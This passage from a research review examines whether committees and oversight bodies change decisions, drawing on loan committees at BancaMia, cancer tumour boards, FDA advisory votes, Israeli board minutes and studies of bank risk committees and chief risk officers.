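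The committee could approve a loan, change its size or length, or reject it. If the members could not decide, they could refer the application to a regional manager or send the officer back for more information. Both options were expensive. Regional managers each supervised 15 to 80 offices and earned at least four times a loan officer's basic wage. The members had little reason to avoid the expense, because their bonuses depended on the branch's loans and repayments, regardless of who made the decision.

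Under the bank's ordinary procedure, committees rejected one of the 298 applications they decided. Paravisini and Schoar attribute this to the loan officers, who dropped weak applicants in the field and advised risky ones to ask for smaller loans. The officers probably did some of this because they expected the committee to review their applications, but officers whose bonuses depended on repayment had a reason to be careful even without a committee.

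The committees did change many of the loans they approved. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often they changed the amount, about 70% in one table and 92% in the text. On average, the approved amount differed from the request by $266, or 17% of the average request. Counting only refusals would have shown almost no effect from these committees.

Shortly before the experiment, the bank had hired consultants to build a credit score, which estimates the probability of default from facts already in the application file. For four months, in eight urban branches, a research assistant sat in the committee room and used a random number generator to pick one of three procedures as each discussion began:

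- For 335 applications, the committee decided in the usual way, without the score.
- For 563, the committee saw the score before discussing the application.
- For 523, the committee made a provisional decision, then saw the score and could change its mind.

Every application went before a committee, so the experiment tests a change in how committees work and cannot show what the bank would have done without them. The table gives the committees' usual results and the estimated effect of the score, which combines both scoring procedures.

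| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Committee reaches a decision | 89% | Up 4.6 percentage points |
| Committee refers the case to a regional manager | 4.8% | Down 2.3 points |
| Committee asks for more information | 6.3% | Down 1.7 points |
| Time per application | 4.7 minutes | Up 0.76 minutes |

The score cut the number of undecided cases by about two-fifths and referrals by almost half. The evidence that it reduced requests for more information is statistically weaker. Members also worked harder, and spent most of the extra time on applications that were already slow to assess.

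The provisional decisions help to explain why. Members made them with the same information as committees that never saw a score, yet they reached a decision 3.9 points more often. After they saw the score, the gain rose to 5.2 points, so about three-quarters of it came before the score appeared. Seeing the score changed only eight of the 523 provisional decisions. In seven of these, the committee approved a loan it had provisionally referred, and in the eighth it referred a loan it had provisionally approved.

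Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the score worked mainly through incentives. Members who knew that an independent estimate was about to appear made better use of the facts they already had. Their precise motive is uncertain, since nobody's pay depended on the score, but they may have wanted to look like good judges of risk. Another possibility is that members risked less by making a provisional decision because it was not binding.

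The score changed who decided on applications more than it changed the outcomes. An application was about equally likely to end in a loan whether or not the committee had the score. Committees with the score rejected slightly more applications, but Paravisini and Schoar infer that a regional manager, or the same committee at a second meeting, would have rejected these anyway. BancaMia benefited because its managers saved time. Halving referrals might be less welcome at a bank that reviews very large exposures, because its senior managers learn of trouble through escalation.

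The full effect on committees was probably larger than these averages suggest. In the first month, committees reached a decision 8 percentage points more often with the score than without it. By the third month the gap had disappeared, because committees had begun to decide just as often without the score. They had apparently learned to guess it from the file.

The evidence that the loans themselves improved is less certain. In the randomised comparison, 9.5% of loans without the score were in default after 12 months, against about 9% of loans with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight branches with eight similar ones that did not take part. Relative to those branches, the default rate fell by 1.2 points and the return on lending rose by 1.5 points. Both results are statistically marginal, and they depend on the two sets of branches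 being alike in every other way that mattered.

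## Counts of changed decisions in hospitals, drug regulation and boardrooms

At BancaMia, Paravisini and Schoar could compare the loan an applicant requested with the loan the committee approved. Some other forums also record both the original proposal and the final decision, and researchers have used these records to count how often proposals changed. Most of these counts come from cancer care.

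### Cancer meetings that review a treatment plan

At a multidisciplinary team meeting, or tumour board, cancer specialists review a patient's scans and tissue samples and advise the treating doctor. They usually spend about four minutes on each patient, a little less than a BancaMia committee spent on a small loan.

*The Value of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings for Patients with Gastrointestinal Malignancies* (Basta, Bolle and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 16 studies with 8,018 patients. In four studies, teams changed the referring doctor's diagnosis in 18.4% to 26.9% of cases. In nine studies, they changed the treatment plan in 23.0% to 41.7% of cases.

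Some of these changes were much larger than others. In Oxenberg and colleagues' study of 149 patients, the team changed 53 plans. It added a treatment before the planned one in 15 cases and made a major change, such as a different type of surgery or chemotherapy, in the other 38. In a Dutch study by van Hagen and colleagues, 29 of the 87 changes were requests for more tests, which delayed the choice of treatment.

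Plans often changed because the specialists read the evidence differently. Pawlik and colleagues followed 203 patients with pancreatic cancer, and the team revised 38 diagnoses. Of those 38 patients, 26 had cancer that had already spread and four had a benign disease. New diagnoses or stages led to 77% of the treatment changes in that study, but only a third in Zhang and colleagues' study of liver cancer. Six of the nine studies gave no reasons for the changes.

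### Whether anyone wrote down the first plan

The range is wide in large part because many patients had no initial plan on record. In New Zealand, Fernando and colleagues studied 459 patients whose cases went to a meeting, but only 94 had a recorded initial plan. The team changed 22 of those plans, or 23%, which is the bottom of the range. The top comes from the liver study, where 168 of 343 patients had an initial plan and the team changed 70 of them. The changes affected about 5% and 20% of all patients discussed in the two studies. Nobody can tell how many of the patients without a recorded plan would have had a different treatment without the meeting.

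Six other studies in the review, with no such gap reported, found that 26% to 36% of plans changed. Basta and colleagues also list a study of 551 patients in which the team revised about a fifth of diagnoses but advised different management in only 5.8% of cases. They left this result out of their range for treatment plans. Prospective studies of various cancers, which follow patients from before the meeting, found changes in 18.5% to 36% of plans, according to *Efficacy of the multidisciplinary tumor board conference in gynecologic oncology*. Retrospective studies of gynaecological cancers found changes in 4.8% to 19.8%, though the difference may come from the type of cancer as well as the method.

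A quarter to a third is therefore a reasonable estimate for the cases doctors bring to these meetings, but it is probably too high for cancer patients in general. In most of the reviewed studies, the treating doctor chose which cases to present, and doctors are likely to bring those they are unsure about.

Other researchers, who had no plans for individual patients, compared patients treated before and after a hospital set up its meetings. Freeman and colleagues found that the share of oesophageal cancer patients who had a full set of staging tests, which show how far a cancer has spread, rose from 67% to 97%. This comparison can capture changes doctors make in anticipation of a meeting, such as ordering tests because colleagues will ask for them. But it also includes the effects of every other improvement made in the same years, and none of the reviewed studies adjusted for changes in treatment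 over time.

### From recommendation to treatment

Hospitals carried out 90% to 100% of the teams' decisions in the studies that measured this. When they did not, the reason was the patient's other illnesses in 45% of cases, the patient's own wishes in 35% and the treating doctor's disagreement in 5%.

Many of those decisions confirmed the doctor's original plan, which makes the high rate less surprising. But doctors must have carried out most of the changes too. In Bumm and colleagues' study of a German hospital, the team rejected or modified 36% of plans, and doctors carried out 96% of its decisions. They therefore carried out at least 32 of every 36 changes, even if every decision they abandoned was a change. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these teams have a good deal of real authority over treatment without having formal authority.

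It is less clear that patients live longer as a result. Ye and colleagues found that five-year survival from colorectal cancer at a Chinese hospital rose from 62.4% to 79.1% after team meetings began, but they too compared earlier patients with later ones. Dickinson and colleagues found no effect on survival in pancreatic cancer, but they studied only 31 patients. *The impact of tumor board on cancer care*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a lung cancer review that found stronger evidence for changes in treatment, such as more surgery, than for longer survival. No study in Basta and colleagues' review found a team doing worse than a single doctor, though they acknowledge that this could reflect publication bias, in which unfavourable results stay unpublished.

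### Votes that the US drug regulator usually follows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a drug. Before deciding, it can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, together with patient, consumer and industry representatives. The members discuss the evidence, normally in public, and usually vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, examined 376 meetings with votes on medical products between 2008 and 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of these it was more restrictive than the committee. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covered only drugs,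 from 2010 to 2021, and found that the FDA followed 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. In their data, whether the departures were mostly more or less restrictive than the votes depends on how long after the vote the FDA's actions are counted.

| Departures on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No approval after a vote in favour | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Approval after a vote against | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

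The last column has smaller totals because Daval and colleagues left out eight votes that a later vote had replaced. After one year the FDA looks stricter than its advisers, and by the end it looks more lenient. Among the drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a vote in favour and 700 days after a vote against. Many companies probably had better evidence by then, so a late approval need not mean that the FDA overruled anyone. The disagreement is clearer in some cases, such as the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, which the FDA approved before it had the trial results that its advisers had voted to wait for.

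### Agreement without influence

Committees voted in favour of 69% of new drugs, leaving out ties, and the FDA approved 63% within a year. If the votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55% of the time by chance (0.69 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 0.37). They matched 86% of the time, so they are clearly related, but this doesn't show that the committees influenced the FDA's decisions.

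The FDA could follow 88% of committee votes without the committee changing any decisions, if officials already agreed with it in 88 of 100 cases and ignored it in the other 12. The rate would also be 88% if officials agreed beforehand in 60 cases and the committee persuaded them in 28 more, but then it would have changed 28 decisions. Researchers would need to know what officials intended just before each vote to distinguish the two scenarios, and neither study had that information.

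Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may be persuaded by its advisers, that the advisers may predict its decision, or that it may arrange the committee to favour the decision it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough test of the last idea. Half of the voting members at 88 meetings were temporary, chosen for expertise relevant to that meeting. If the FDA had used temporary appointments to get the votes it wanted, temporary members should have agreed with its decisions more often than permanent members. The majority vote of temporary members matched the FDA's decision in 87.5% of cases, compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but this difference could be due to chance.

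Zhang, Schwartz and Ross found that the FDA disagreed more often with divided committees than with united ones. Officials may have given more weight to a strong vote. Some drugs may also have been hard to judge, which would split the committee and make officials more likely to reach a different answer on their own.

An advisory forum can also lose influence by receiving fewer cases, which the agreement rate would not show. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while the agreement rate stayed much the same. They cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021.

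The decline later resumed. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, a STAT report reposted by the National Center for Health Research, counts 38 meetings across the whole agency in 2024 and 14 in 2025. It also reports that some staff thought the FDA had sometimes held meetings for political cover. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, called meetings on specific drugs redundant, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. His remark fits the view that advisers mostly confirm what officials already think, though he was arguing for dropping the meetings.

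The FDA went against three of seven advisory committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024. These figures come from a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which McKenzie (2026) reported in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven votes are too few to establish a new rate. In two of the three cases, the FDA granted approval after the committee had voted against it.

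### What directors did with the chief executive's proposals

Company boards have more formal power than these advisers because they can refuse management's proposals. Board minutes are normally private, but eleven Israeli companies, all wholly or partly owned by the government, gave researchers a year's worth. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, coded 2,459 decisions and updates from 402 board and committee meetings. The minutes recorded what each person said and averaged 14 pages per board meeting.

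Directors voted wholly or partly against the chief executive in 2.5% of decisions. They did so in 1% of decisions on business matters and 4.5% of those on personnel and benefits. Management presented a single option in 99% of cases.

However, votes were a small part of what directors did. They asked for more information or a further update on 8% of items and took an initiative on 8.1%. In just over half of the initiatives, they slightly modified management's proposal, such as by revising details of a lease. In the rest, they helped define what the company would do. One board was asked to approve a policy on company cars, spent two meetings comparing it with other firms' policies, and wrote a new one. If initiatives count as changed decisions, directors changed decisions on about one item in 12, more than three times the rate of opposing votes.

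A request for information may change only when a decision is made. Before approving an early-retirement plan, one board asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. It approved the plan at the next meeting, after management had answered. Altogether, directors opposed the chief executive, requested information or took an initiative on 19.2% of items, and did at least one of these in 63% of meetings.

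The minutes also show how directors can drop an objection before a vote. Two boards thought their company's proposed budget was far too large. The first made the chief executive prepare a smaller one. At the second, the chief executive said he saw the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget.

Another company had to replace a major strategic partner. Its chief executive chose the new one and briefed the board afterwards. The directors had only the legal papers left to approve at the meeting, even though the board was entitled to decide company policy.

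These counts could understate the boards' influence. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had no record of conversations outside the boardroom, where a chief executive might learn what directors would reject and adjust a proposal. Boards can also replace the chief executive, as four did or were doing during the year. In at least two cases, the board had forced a departure that could have looked voluntary to outsiders. The sample is also small, and its directors earned only $185 to $350 per meeting, so they may have worked less hard than directors elsewhere.

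### Risk committees in Australian finance

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, found even less evidence of challenge when it looked specifically at oversight of non-financial risk. This term covers failures of systems and processes, breaches of the law, and misconduct by staff. ASIC's *Director and officer oversight of non-financial risk report* (2019) examines seven large financial firms and draws on 60 interviews and more than 29,000 documents.

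ASIC found little evidence in the minutes of board risk committees that directors offered alternative views on management's proposals or pressed managers to act. It accepted that minutes are not the only evidence of what directors do. It also wanted boards to record their key discussion points and reasons for decisions, which suggests that some of the minutes, unlike the much fuller Israeli ones, had too little detail to show whether directors had challenged management.

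A second finding depends less on how the minutes were written. Managers exceeded board-approved limits on non-financial risk for months or years at a time. Such a breach calls for a decision, either to reduce the risk or to accept a higher limit openly. ASIC concluded that boards had tacitly accepted the breaches. It did not publish a rate, and it began the work after a public inquiry had exposed misconduct in the industry, so the findings may not apply to financial firms in general.

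### Comparing the rates

| Forum | Power | Baseline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer team meetings | Advice to the treating doctor | The referring doctor's plan, where one was on record | Teams changed 23.0–41.7% of plans | Basta and colleagues |
| FDA committees, 2008–2015 | Advice to the regulator | None | The FDA departed from 22% of recommendations | Zhang, Schwartz and Ross |
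| FDA drug committees, 2010–2021 | Advice to the regulator | None | The FDA departed from 12% of votes | Daval and colleagues |
| Boards of 11 Israeli companies | Approval or refusal | The chief executive's proposal | Directors opposed 2.5% of proposals and took an initiative on 8.1% of items | Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach |
| Risk committees of seven Australian financial firms | Oversight on behalf of the board | None | No rate; little sign of challenge in the minutes | ASIC |

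Only the hospital and Israeli boardroom figures compare a proposal with the decision that followed. Cancer teams have less formal power than boards because they can only advise, but they changed perhaps ten times as many plans as the directors voted against, and three or four times as many as the directors reshaped.

Part of the gap arises because boards vote on many routine items, including the minutes of their last meeting, while doctors tend to bring cases that need discussion. Access to evidence probably matters as well. A radiologist at a cancer meeting can look at the scan and disagree with the referring doctor's reading, whereas the Israeli directors mostly relied on what the chief executive told them and had one option to consider.

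## Statistical studies of bank risk committees and risk officers

Banks rarely let researchers read their committee minutes, but their public filings show whether they have a risk committee or a chief risk officer (CRO), and their accounts and share prices roughly indicate how much risk they take. If committees and CROs change enough decisions, banks with them should carry different risks from banks without them.

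### An index of strong risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these companies held 78% of the banking system's assets. The final version of the study appeared in 2013. From filings for 1994 to 2009, the two researchers recorded six facts about each company in each year:

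- whether it had a CRO or an equivalent officer
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board committee responsible for risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for the sample

They combined the six measures into a risk management index using principal component analysis, which weights them so that one number captures as much of their variation as possible. A company scores highly if its CRO has high rank and pay and its committee is experienced and busy.

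The index mostly measures the CRO's standing, because having a CRO soon stopped setting companies apart. In 1994, 40% of them had one, and by 2008 all of them did. Over the whole period, the CRO was among the five best-paid executives in about a fifth of the annual observations. One of the index's six components is partly guesswork. Companies only have to disclose the pay of their top five executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that a CRO outside the top five had a salary just below that of the fifth.

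Their main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). The sample average was 4.7%. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets, and better share returns. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher index in one year went with lower tail risk in the next, even when the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years.

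In the unadjusted data, companies with an above-median index had significantly lower tail risk than the rest, but the correlation between tail risk and the previous year's index was too weak to distinguish from chance. Adjusting for size matters because large companies tend to have both stronger risk functions and more risky business outside banking.

An earlier version of the study (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) also found that companies with a high index held fewer private-label mortgage securities, which have no government-backed guarantee. These holdings reflect a bank's decisions more directly than its share price does, because somebody at the bank has to agree to buy the securities.

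### Why careful banks are hard to compare with others

A bank with cautious managers may take small risks and also give its CRO a high rank. Its index would then be high and its risk low even if the CRO never changed a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel and contrast it with a hedging channel, in which a bank that plans to take large risks hires a strong risk team to manage them. With hedging, the strongest teams would work at the riskiest banks, which would make a useful team look ineffective.

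They found signs of both. Companies with less capital and more derivatives trading had a higher index, which is consistent with hedging. But companies with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had a lower index in the following decade and did not strengthen their risk functions more than others did. This suggests some banks have a lasting culture of taking large risks with weak controls.

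Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude. After a bad year, a board might both sell risky assets and promote the CRO, and the promotion would appear to have reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain their whole result, though they acknowledged that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

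The literature review in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) reports mixed results from other studies of banks that chose for themselves whether to have a risk committee or chief risk officer (CRO). Hines and Peters (2015) examined financial institutions that voluntarily formed a risk committee between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that hiring a CRO led banks to use more derivatives. They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something responsible to feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards.

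### A law that forced some banks to set up committees

The Dodd-Frank Act made it possible to study banks that set up a risk committee because the law required it. Listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a board risk committee by July 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer (CRO) by January 2015. Many already had both when the law passed in 2010.

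Balasubramanyan and colleagues collected data on 94 companies from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 52 were above the $10 billion threshold both in 2010 and in June 2014, the date that determined who had to comply. When the law passed, 38 of the 52 already had a risk committee and 14 did not.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in risk at the 38 other banks from the change at the 14 banks the law forced to act. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the end of the financial crisis or other parts of Dodd-Frank, should cancel out. They left out the years in which one of the 14 had not yet set up its committee. Their main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of daily share returns.

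| | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 banks forced to set up a committee | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |
| 38 banks that already had one | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.4 points |

Volatility fell by 0.4 points less at the forced banks, though the gap could be due to chance. The gap shrank to about 0.1 points, with a t-value of 0.8, after the researchers adjusted for size, profitability, capital and other differences. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values between about −2 and 2 are consistent with no effect.

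These rounded figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.25 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of 0.35. Median volatility was 1.7%, so the committees could have cut it by almost a tenth or raised it by a fifth. Another test counted only committees that met three of the law's requirements: a separate committee, an independent chair and at least quarterly meetings. It estimated a fall of 0.1 points, with a t-value of −0.8, and a cut of up to a fifth was plausible. The comparison therefore rules out a very large effect on volatility but not a moderate one.

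Difference-in-differences also assumes that risk in the two groups of banks would have moved in parallel without the law. It did so before the crisis, but during the crisis it rose more at the banks that already had committees, so it had further to fall afterwards. This could explain why risk appeared to fall less at the banks forced to set up committees. When the researchers dropped 2008 and 2009, the estimated effect of a committee was almost exactly zero.

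Among the 23 banks above $50 billion, only four had to appoint a CRO. Surprisingly, the volatility of these four rose by 0.4 points, or almost a quarter of the median, relative to the other 19 (t = 3.5). The crisis may explain this result too, because without 2008 and 2009 the estimate became a small fall that could easily be due to chance. In any case, four banks are too few to support a conclusion about CROs in general.

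One measure did suggest that committees made banks safer. Moody's estimates each company's probability of default over the coming year, and the median in the sample was about 0.4%. Excluding the crisis years, this probability fell by about 0.24 percentage points more at banks that had to set up a committee than at the others (t = −3.2). The paper concludes that the effect on default risk disappears without those years, but this figure from its own table contradicts that. The banks that had to set up a committee also started with higher default probabilities than the others, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

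### Banks just above and below the threshold

Only banks above $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee. Since a bank with $11 billion is otherwise much like one with $9 billion, volatility should drop abruptly at $10 billion if committees reduce risk. Balasubramanyan and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test for such an abrupt change among banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion in assets in the years after 2010. They compared banks that had set up a committee as required with smaller banks that had not set one up.

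They found no drop, but had only 69 annual observations. With the stricter definition of a committee, they had 75 observations and estimated a fall of 0.2 points, with a t-value of −0.5. These rounded figures would be compatible even with committees halving volatility. The researchers could not run the test for CROs because only three suitable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold. Other Dodd-Frank rules, including some stress tests, also started at $10 billion, so even a clear drop would have been hard to attribute to committees.

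Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues' *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), the final version of the study, again found no evidence that committees or CROs affect bank risk. The researchers summarised the study in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They had extended the data to 2018 and run 120 versions of the tests, using five measures of risk. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the tests and significantly higher in 14%, with no significant effect in the other 83%.

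At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results in each direction out of 120 tests. About four significant results showed lower risk and 17 showed higher risk. But the tests reuse the same banks, so a few unusual banks could produce many of the 17. For the same reason, running 120 tests does not make up for having so few forced banks.

The 2019 paper offers two explanations for the lack of an effect. Banks may have set up committees without giving them any power, or the committees may have made banks look at risk more closely, after which some chose to take less risk and others more. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) offers a third possibility, that the banks that stood to benefit had committees before the law.

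The word "risk" appeared an average of 322 times in banks' annual filings to shareholders in 2015, up from 170 in 2005. The increase was about as large at banks that already had a risk committee as at those the law required to set one up, so the mandate does not seem to have caused it.

### Committees that banks chose for themselves

*Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) argues that a risk committee is more useful to a bank with complex business. A bank that mostly makes loans can judge them from accounting figures, which its audit committee already checks. A more complex bank also depends on forecasts of possible losses, and directors need time and specialist knowledge to judge whether these are reliable. One drawback of a committee is that other directors may pay less attention to risk once a few colleagues specialise in it. Large, complex banks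 should therefore be the most likely to want a committee, and before Dodd-Frank they were the most likely to have one.

Under this theory, a committee won't necessarily reduce risk. A board that works for shareholders wants the amount of risk that is best for them, and the bank may have been taking too little. In a summary of the paper, Stulz added that a board might accept more risk once it had more confidence in the bank's measurements.

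The 2021 paper found no evidence that banks with a committee had lower risk or performed better, either during the financial crisis or after adding a committee between 2003 and 2018. In the 2026 published version, Stulz and colleagues again found no fall in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank forced to set up a committee. But they now reported lower risk at banks that had set one up voluntarily before the law, especially if its members had more risk expertise.

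The new finding depends on the measure of risk. After banks voluntarily created a risk committee, which the researchers defined as creating one before 2010, they lost less on their worst trading days, but their shares were more volatile overall and their returns were lower. An increase from no experts on the committee to half the members was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25% of assets, a large change when the average was about 0.5%. Expertise was also associated with a higher Sharpe ratio (the return on a share above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility), but had no clear link with losses on the worst days.

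The researchers counted members as experts if they had served on another firm's risk committee, worked as a chief financial officer or treasurer elsewhere, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. This definition is loose, because many people with an MBA have never managed a bank's risks. Banks that recruit experienced directors to a voluntary committee may also be more careful in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli's index is hard to interpret for the same reason.

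The two versions are compatible, since committees could help some banks without lowering risk on average. But when researchers divide a sample into groups and try several measures, some differences will appear by chance, so the finding about voluntary committees needs to be confirmed with other banks or later years. It also has to be reconciled with the crisis results, where the 24 large banks that had a committee in 2006 did no better on any measure of risk than the 37 that had none.

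### What committee chairs told the researchers

Stulz and colleagues also asked chairs of risk committees what their committees do. Their 2021 working paper mentions 20 chairs at financial institutions. The published version reports 19 interviews, held in 2017, and concentrates on the 14 with chairs at banks. The interviews averaged more than two hours.

The chairs described themselves as active monitors. They dealt mainly with the CRO, often between meetings and without the chief executive, and valued a relationship in which the CRO would phone them early about a problem. Committee members also gave advice, and sometimes knew more than the bank's own risk staff about trouble developing in an industry. No chair wanted to return the work to the audit committee, even where the board had formed the risk committee because of Dodd-Frank.

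These activities could change decisions, but the researchers did not count how many decisions changed. They asked how often the committee disagreed with management over risk policy, and the average answer was 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied also rarely opposed management. In both cases, directors may have had few objections, or managers may have dealt with them in advance.

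The chairs complained mainly about time. They estimated that their committees spent about half of each meeting on regulatory matters, such as preparing for or responding to inspections. This included the Dodd-Frank stress tests, which took some committees substantial time. The 2021 paper presented contact with regulators partly as a way for them to monitor and influence a bank's risk-taking. In the 2026 version, Stulz and colleagues emphasised that tasks imposed by regulators limit the committee's own monitoring.

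It is less clear how much monitoring these tasks displace. The researchers used two language models to assess from the bank transcripts whether each committee had enough time for new or developing issues. Among transcripts with clear evidence, one model's output was "yes" for 38% and the other's was "yes" for 75%. Some regulatory work may also cover risks that the committee would have had to discuss anyway.

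Chairs who volunteer for a long interview are probably not typical, and they have an obvious reason to describe their committees as active. The researchers began with a list of 203 firms and interviewed fewer than one in ten of the chairs. In 2021 the researchers also disclosed ties to the industry. One chaired a bank's board, and two others had consulted for financial institutions or on bank governance. Interviews with the CROs and business heads who appear before these committees would help check the chairs' accounts.

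### From bank risk back to decisions

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index mainly reflects the CRO's rank and pay and the committee's experience and activity. Dodd-Frank required banks to create a committee but could not make executives listen to it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the index comes closer to measuring real authority, while the Dodd-Frank natural experiment tested the effect of adding formal authority. *Risk governance*, another study of American bank holding companies, also looked at practice and found that how boards set risk appetite was strongly associated with both performance and tail risk, though this too could reflect differences between the banks.

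An average can also stay the same when banks change in opposite directions. Suppose half of a group of banks have a volatility of 1.5% and half have 1.9%, and new committees move them all to 1.7%. Every committee has changed its bank's decisions, but average volatility is still 1.7%. Researchers could look for such changes by testing whether banks became more alike after setting up committees. The main tests of the Dodd-Frank mandate compared averages, so they would not detect them.

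A committee could also make valuable changes that are too small to see in a share price. Halving the risk on loans that account for 5% of a bank's total risk would reduce the total by about 2.5%. The margin of error in the main difference-in-differences estimate was around 14% of median volatility, more than five times that.

A risk committee may also have aims other than lowering risk. Shareholders gain when a risky loan pays off, while depositors, insurers and taxpayers may bear part of the loss when a bank fails. A committee that serves shareholders well could therefore approve risks that a regulator would want it to refuse. Congress intended the mandate to make the financial system safer, so the lack of a measurable fall in risk counts against it, even if the committees improved decisions for shareholders.

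These studies cover only the board's risk committee and the CRO, not the management committees below them, which rarely appear in public filings. Even if a board committee had no effect on a bank's overall risk, a credit committee several levels below it could still change loans every week, as the committees at BancaMia did.

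## Fieldwork inside banks and engineering organisations

A bank's public filings may show that it has a CRO, but not what the CRO says to a manager who wants to make a risky loan. Some researchers have tried to find out by interviewing risk staff at length or spending weeks inside their organisations. At several of the places they studied, risk staff influenced decisions before a committee met, or without any committee.

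### Seven banks with different ideas of risk work

Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, asked why similar banks used their risk staff so differently. She conducted 75 interviews between 2001 and 2005 at two large banks, which she calls Fraser Bank and Goethebank, and another 53 at five more banks by 2010. Fraser and Goethebank had both set up risk functions after heavy losses, and both used similar models. She found that risk officers regularly influenced key strategic decisions at Goethebank, but found no sign of this at Fraser.

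Fraser's risk staff tried to measure as many risks as possible and combine them into one figure, economic capital, which estimates the largest loss a business is likely to suffer. The bank used this figure to judge each business's performance and set pay. In the mid-1990s, the economic capital team came to believe that some businesses were taking more risk than the figures showed, and it proposed a new method. The fastest-growing and highest-earning business called its new allocation unacceptably high. The dispute lasted two years, and the head of the team and his staff eventually left the bank.

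His successor came from the business that had defeated him. A steering group of risk and finance directors and representatives of the most powerful businesses then oversaw the work. In November 2002 it unanimously approved a method that raised allocations across the board without radically changing any one division's. The original question had been whether one division was taking too much risk. The group did change how the bank allocated capital, but it probably reached agreement partly because no division lost much relative to the others.

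Goethebank's risk officers trusted models less and spent more time on risks they could not measure. The chief risk officer set the agenda of the board's risk committee. In risk meetings at the bank's insurance business, the figures took 15 to 30 minutes, and special reviews, in which line managers presented strategic issues, took 45 to 90 minutes.

Access to the board did not guarantee action. In 2002 the economic capital team noticed a worsening trend in the insurance business's share portfolio, but the bank responded only after the losses appeared in its accounts. Mikes describes the risk officers' agendas, reports and discussions at Goethebank in detail, but does not trace a particular strategic decision that the officers changed. Her finding that they had regular influence therefore rests mainly on what people told her, and she followed events largely from the risk officers' point of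 view.

Risk officers' views of their job differed across the other five banks. At Bank B, the CRO helped set the agenda of the capital and risk committee but kept strategy out of its discussions. After the bank's heavy losses in the financial crisis, its director of risk methods told Mikes that he had not even suggested acting earlier, "because it's not my job".

Bank E's risk officers had to approve each large corporate loan, some of them close to $1 billion. The deputy CRO recalled refusing a loan to a sugar company with good accounts because its business depended on American subsidies. The subsidies later ended and the company failed. This is the study's clearest example of a risk review changing a decision, although an officer asked about good judgement is more likely to remember this refusal than one that lost the bank a sound client.

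Bank E's officers also influenced proposals before bankers submitted them. The chief credit officer got to know the bankers well enough to tell when enthusiasm for a deal was distorting their judgement. He told senior bankers which trends he was watching, so they knew in advance when he would start to restrict lending. A banker who knew this could shrink a loan before submitting it, or drop it.

### Tools that managers could use themselves

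Risk staff without the power to refuse a loan have to persuade managers to use their work. In *How do risk managers become influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2014) followed two banks based in Britain for five years. They argue that earlier research concentrated on formal structures and personal contacts and neglected the tools that risk managers adopt and adapt, such as scenarios and reports.

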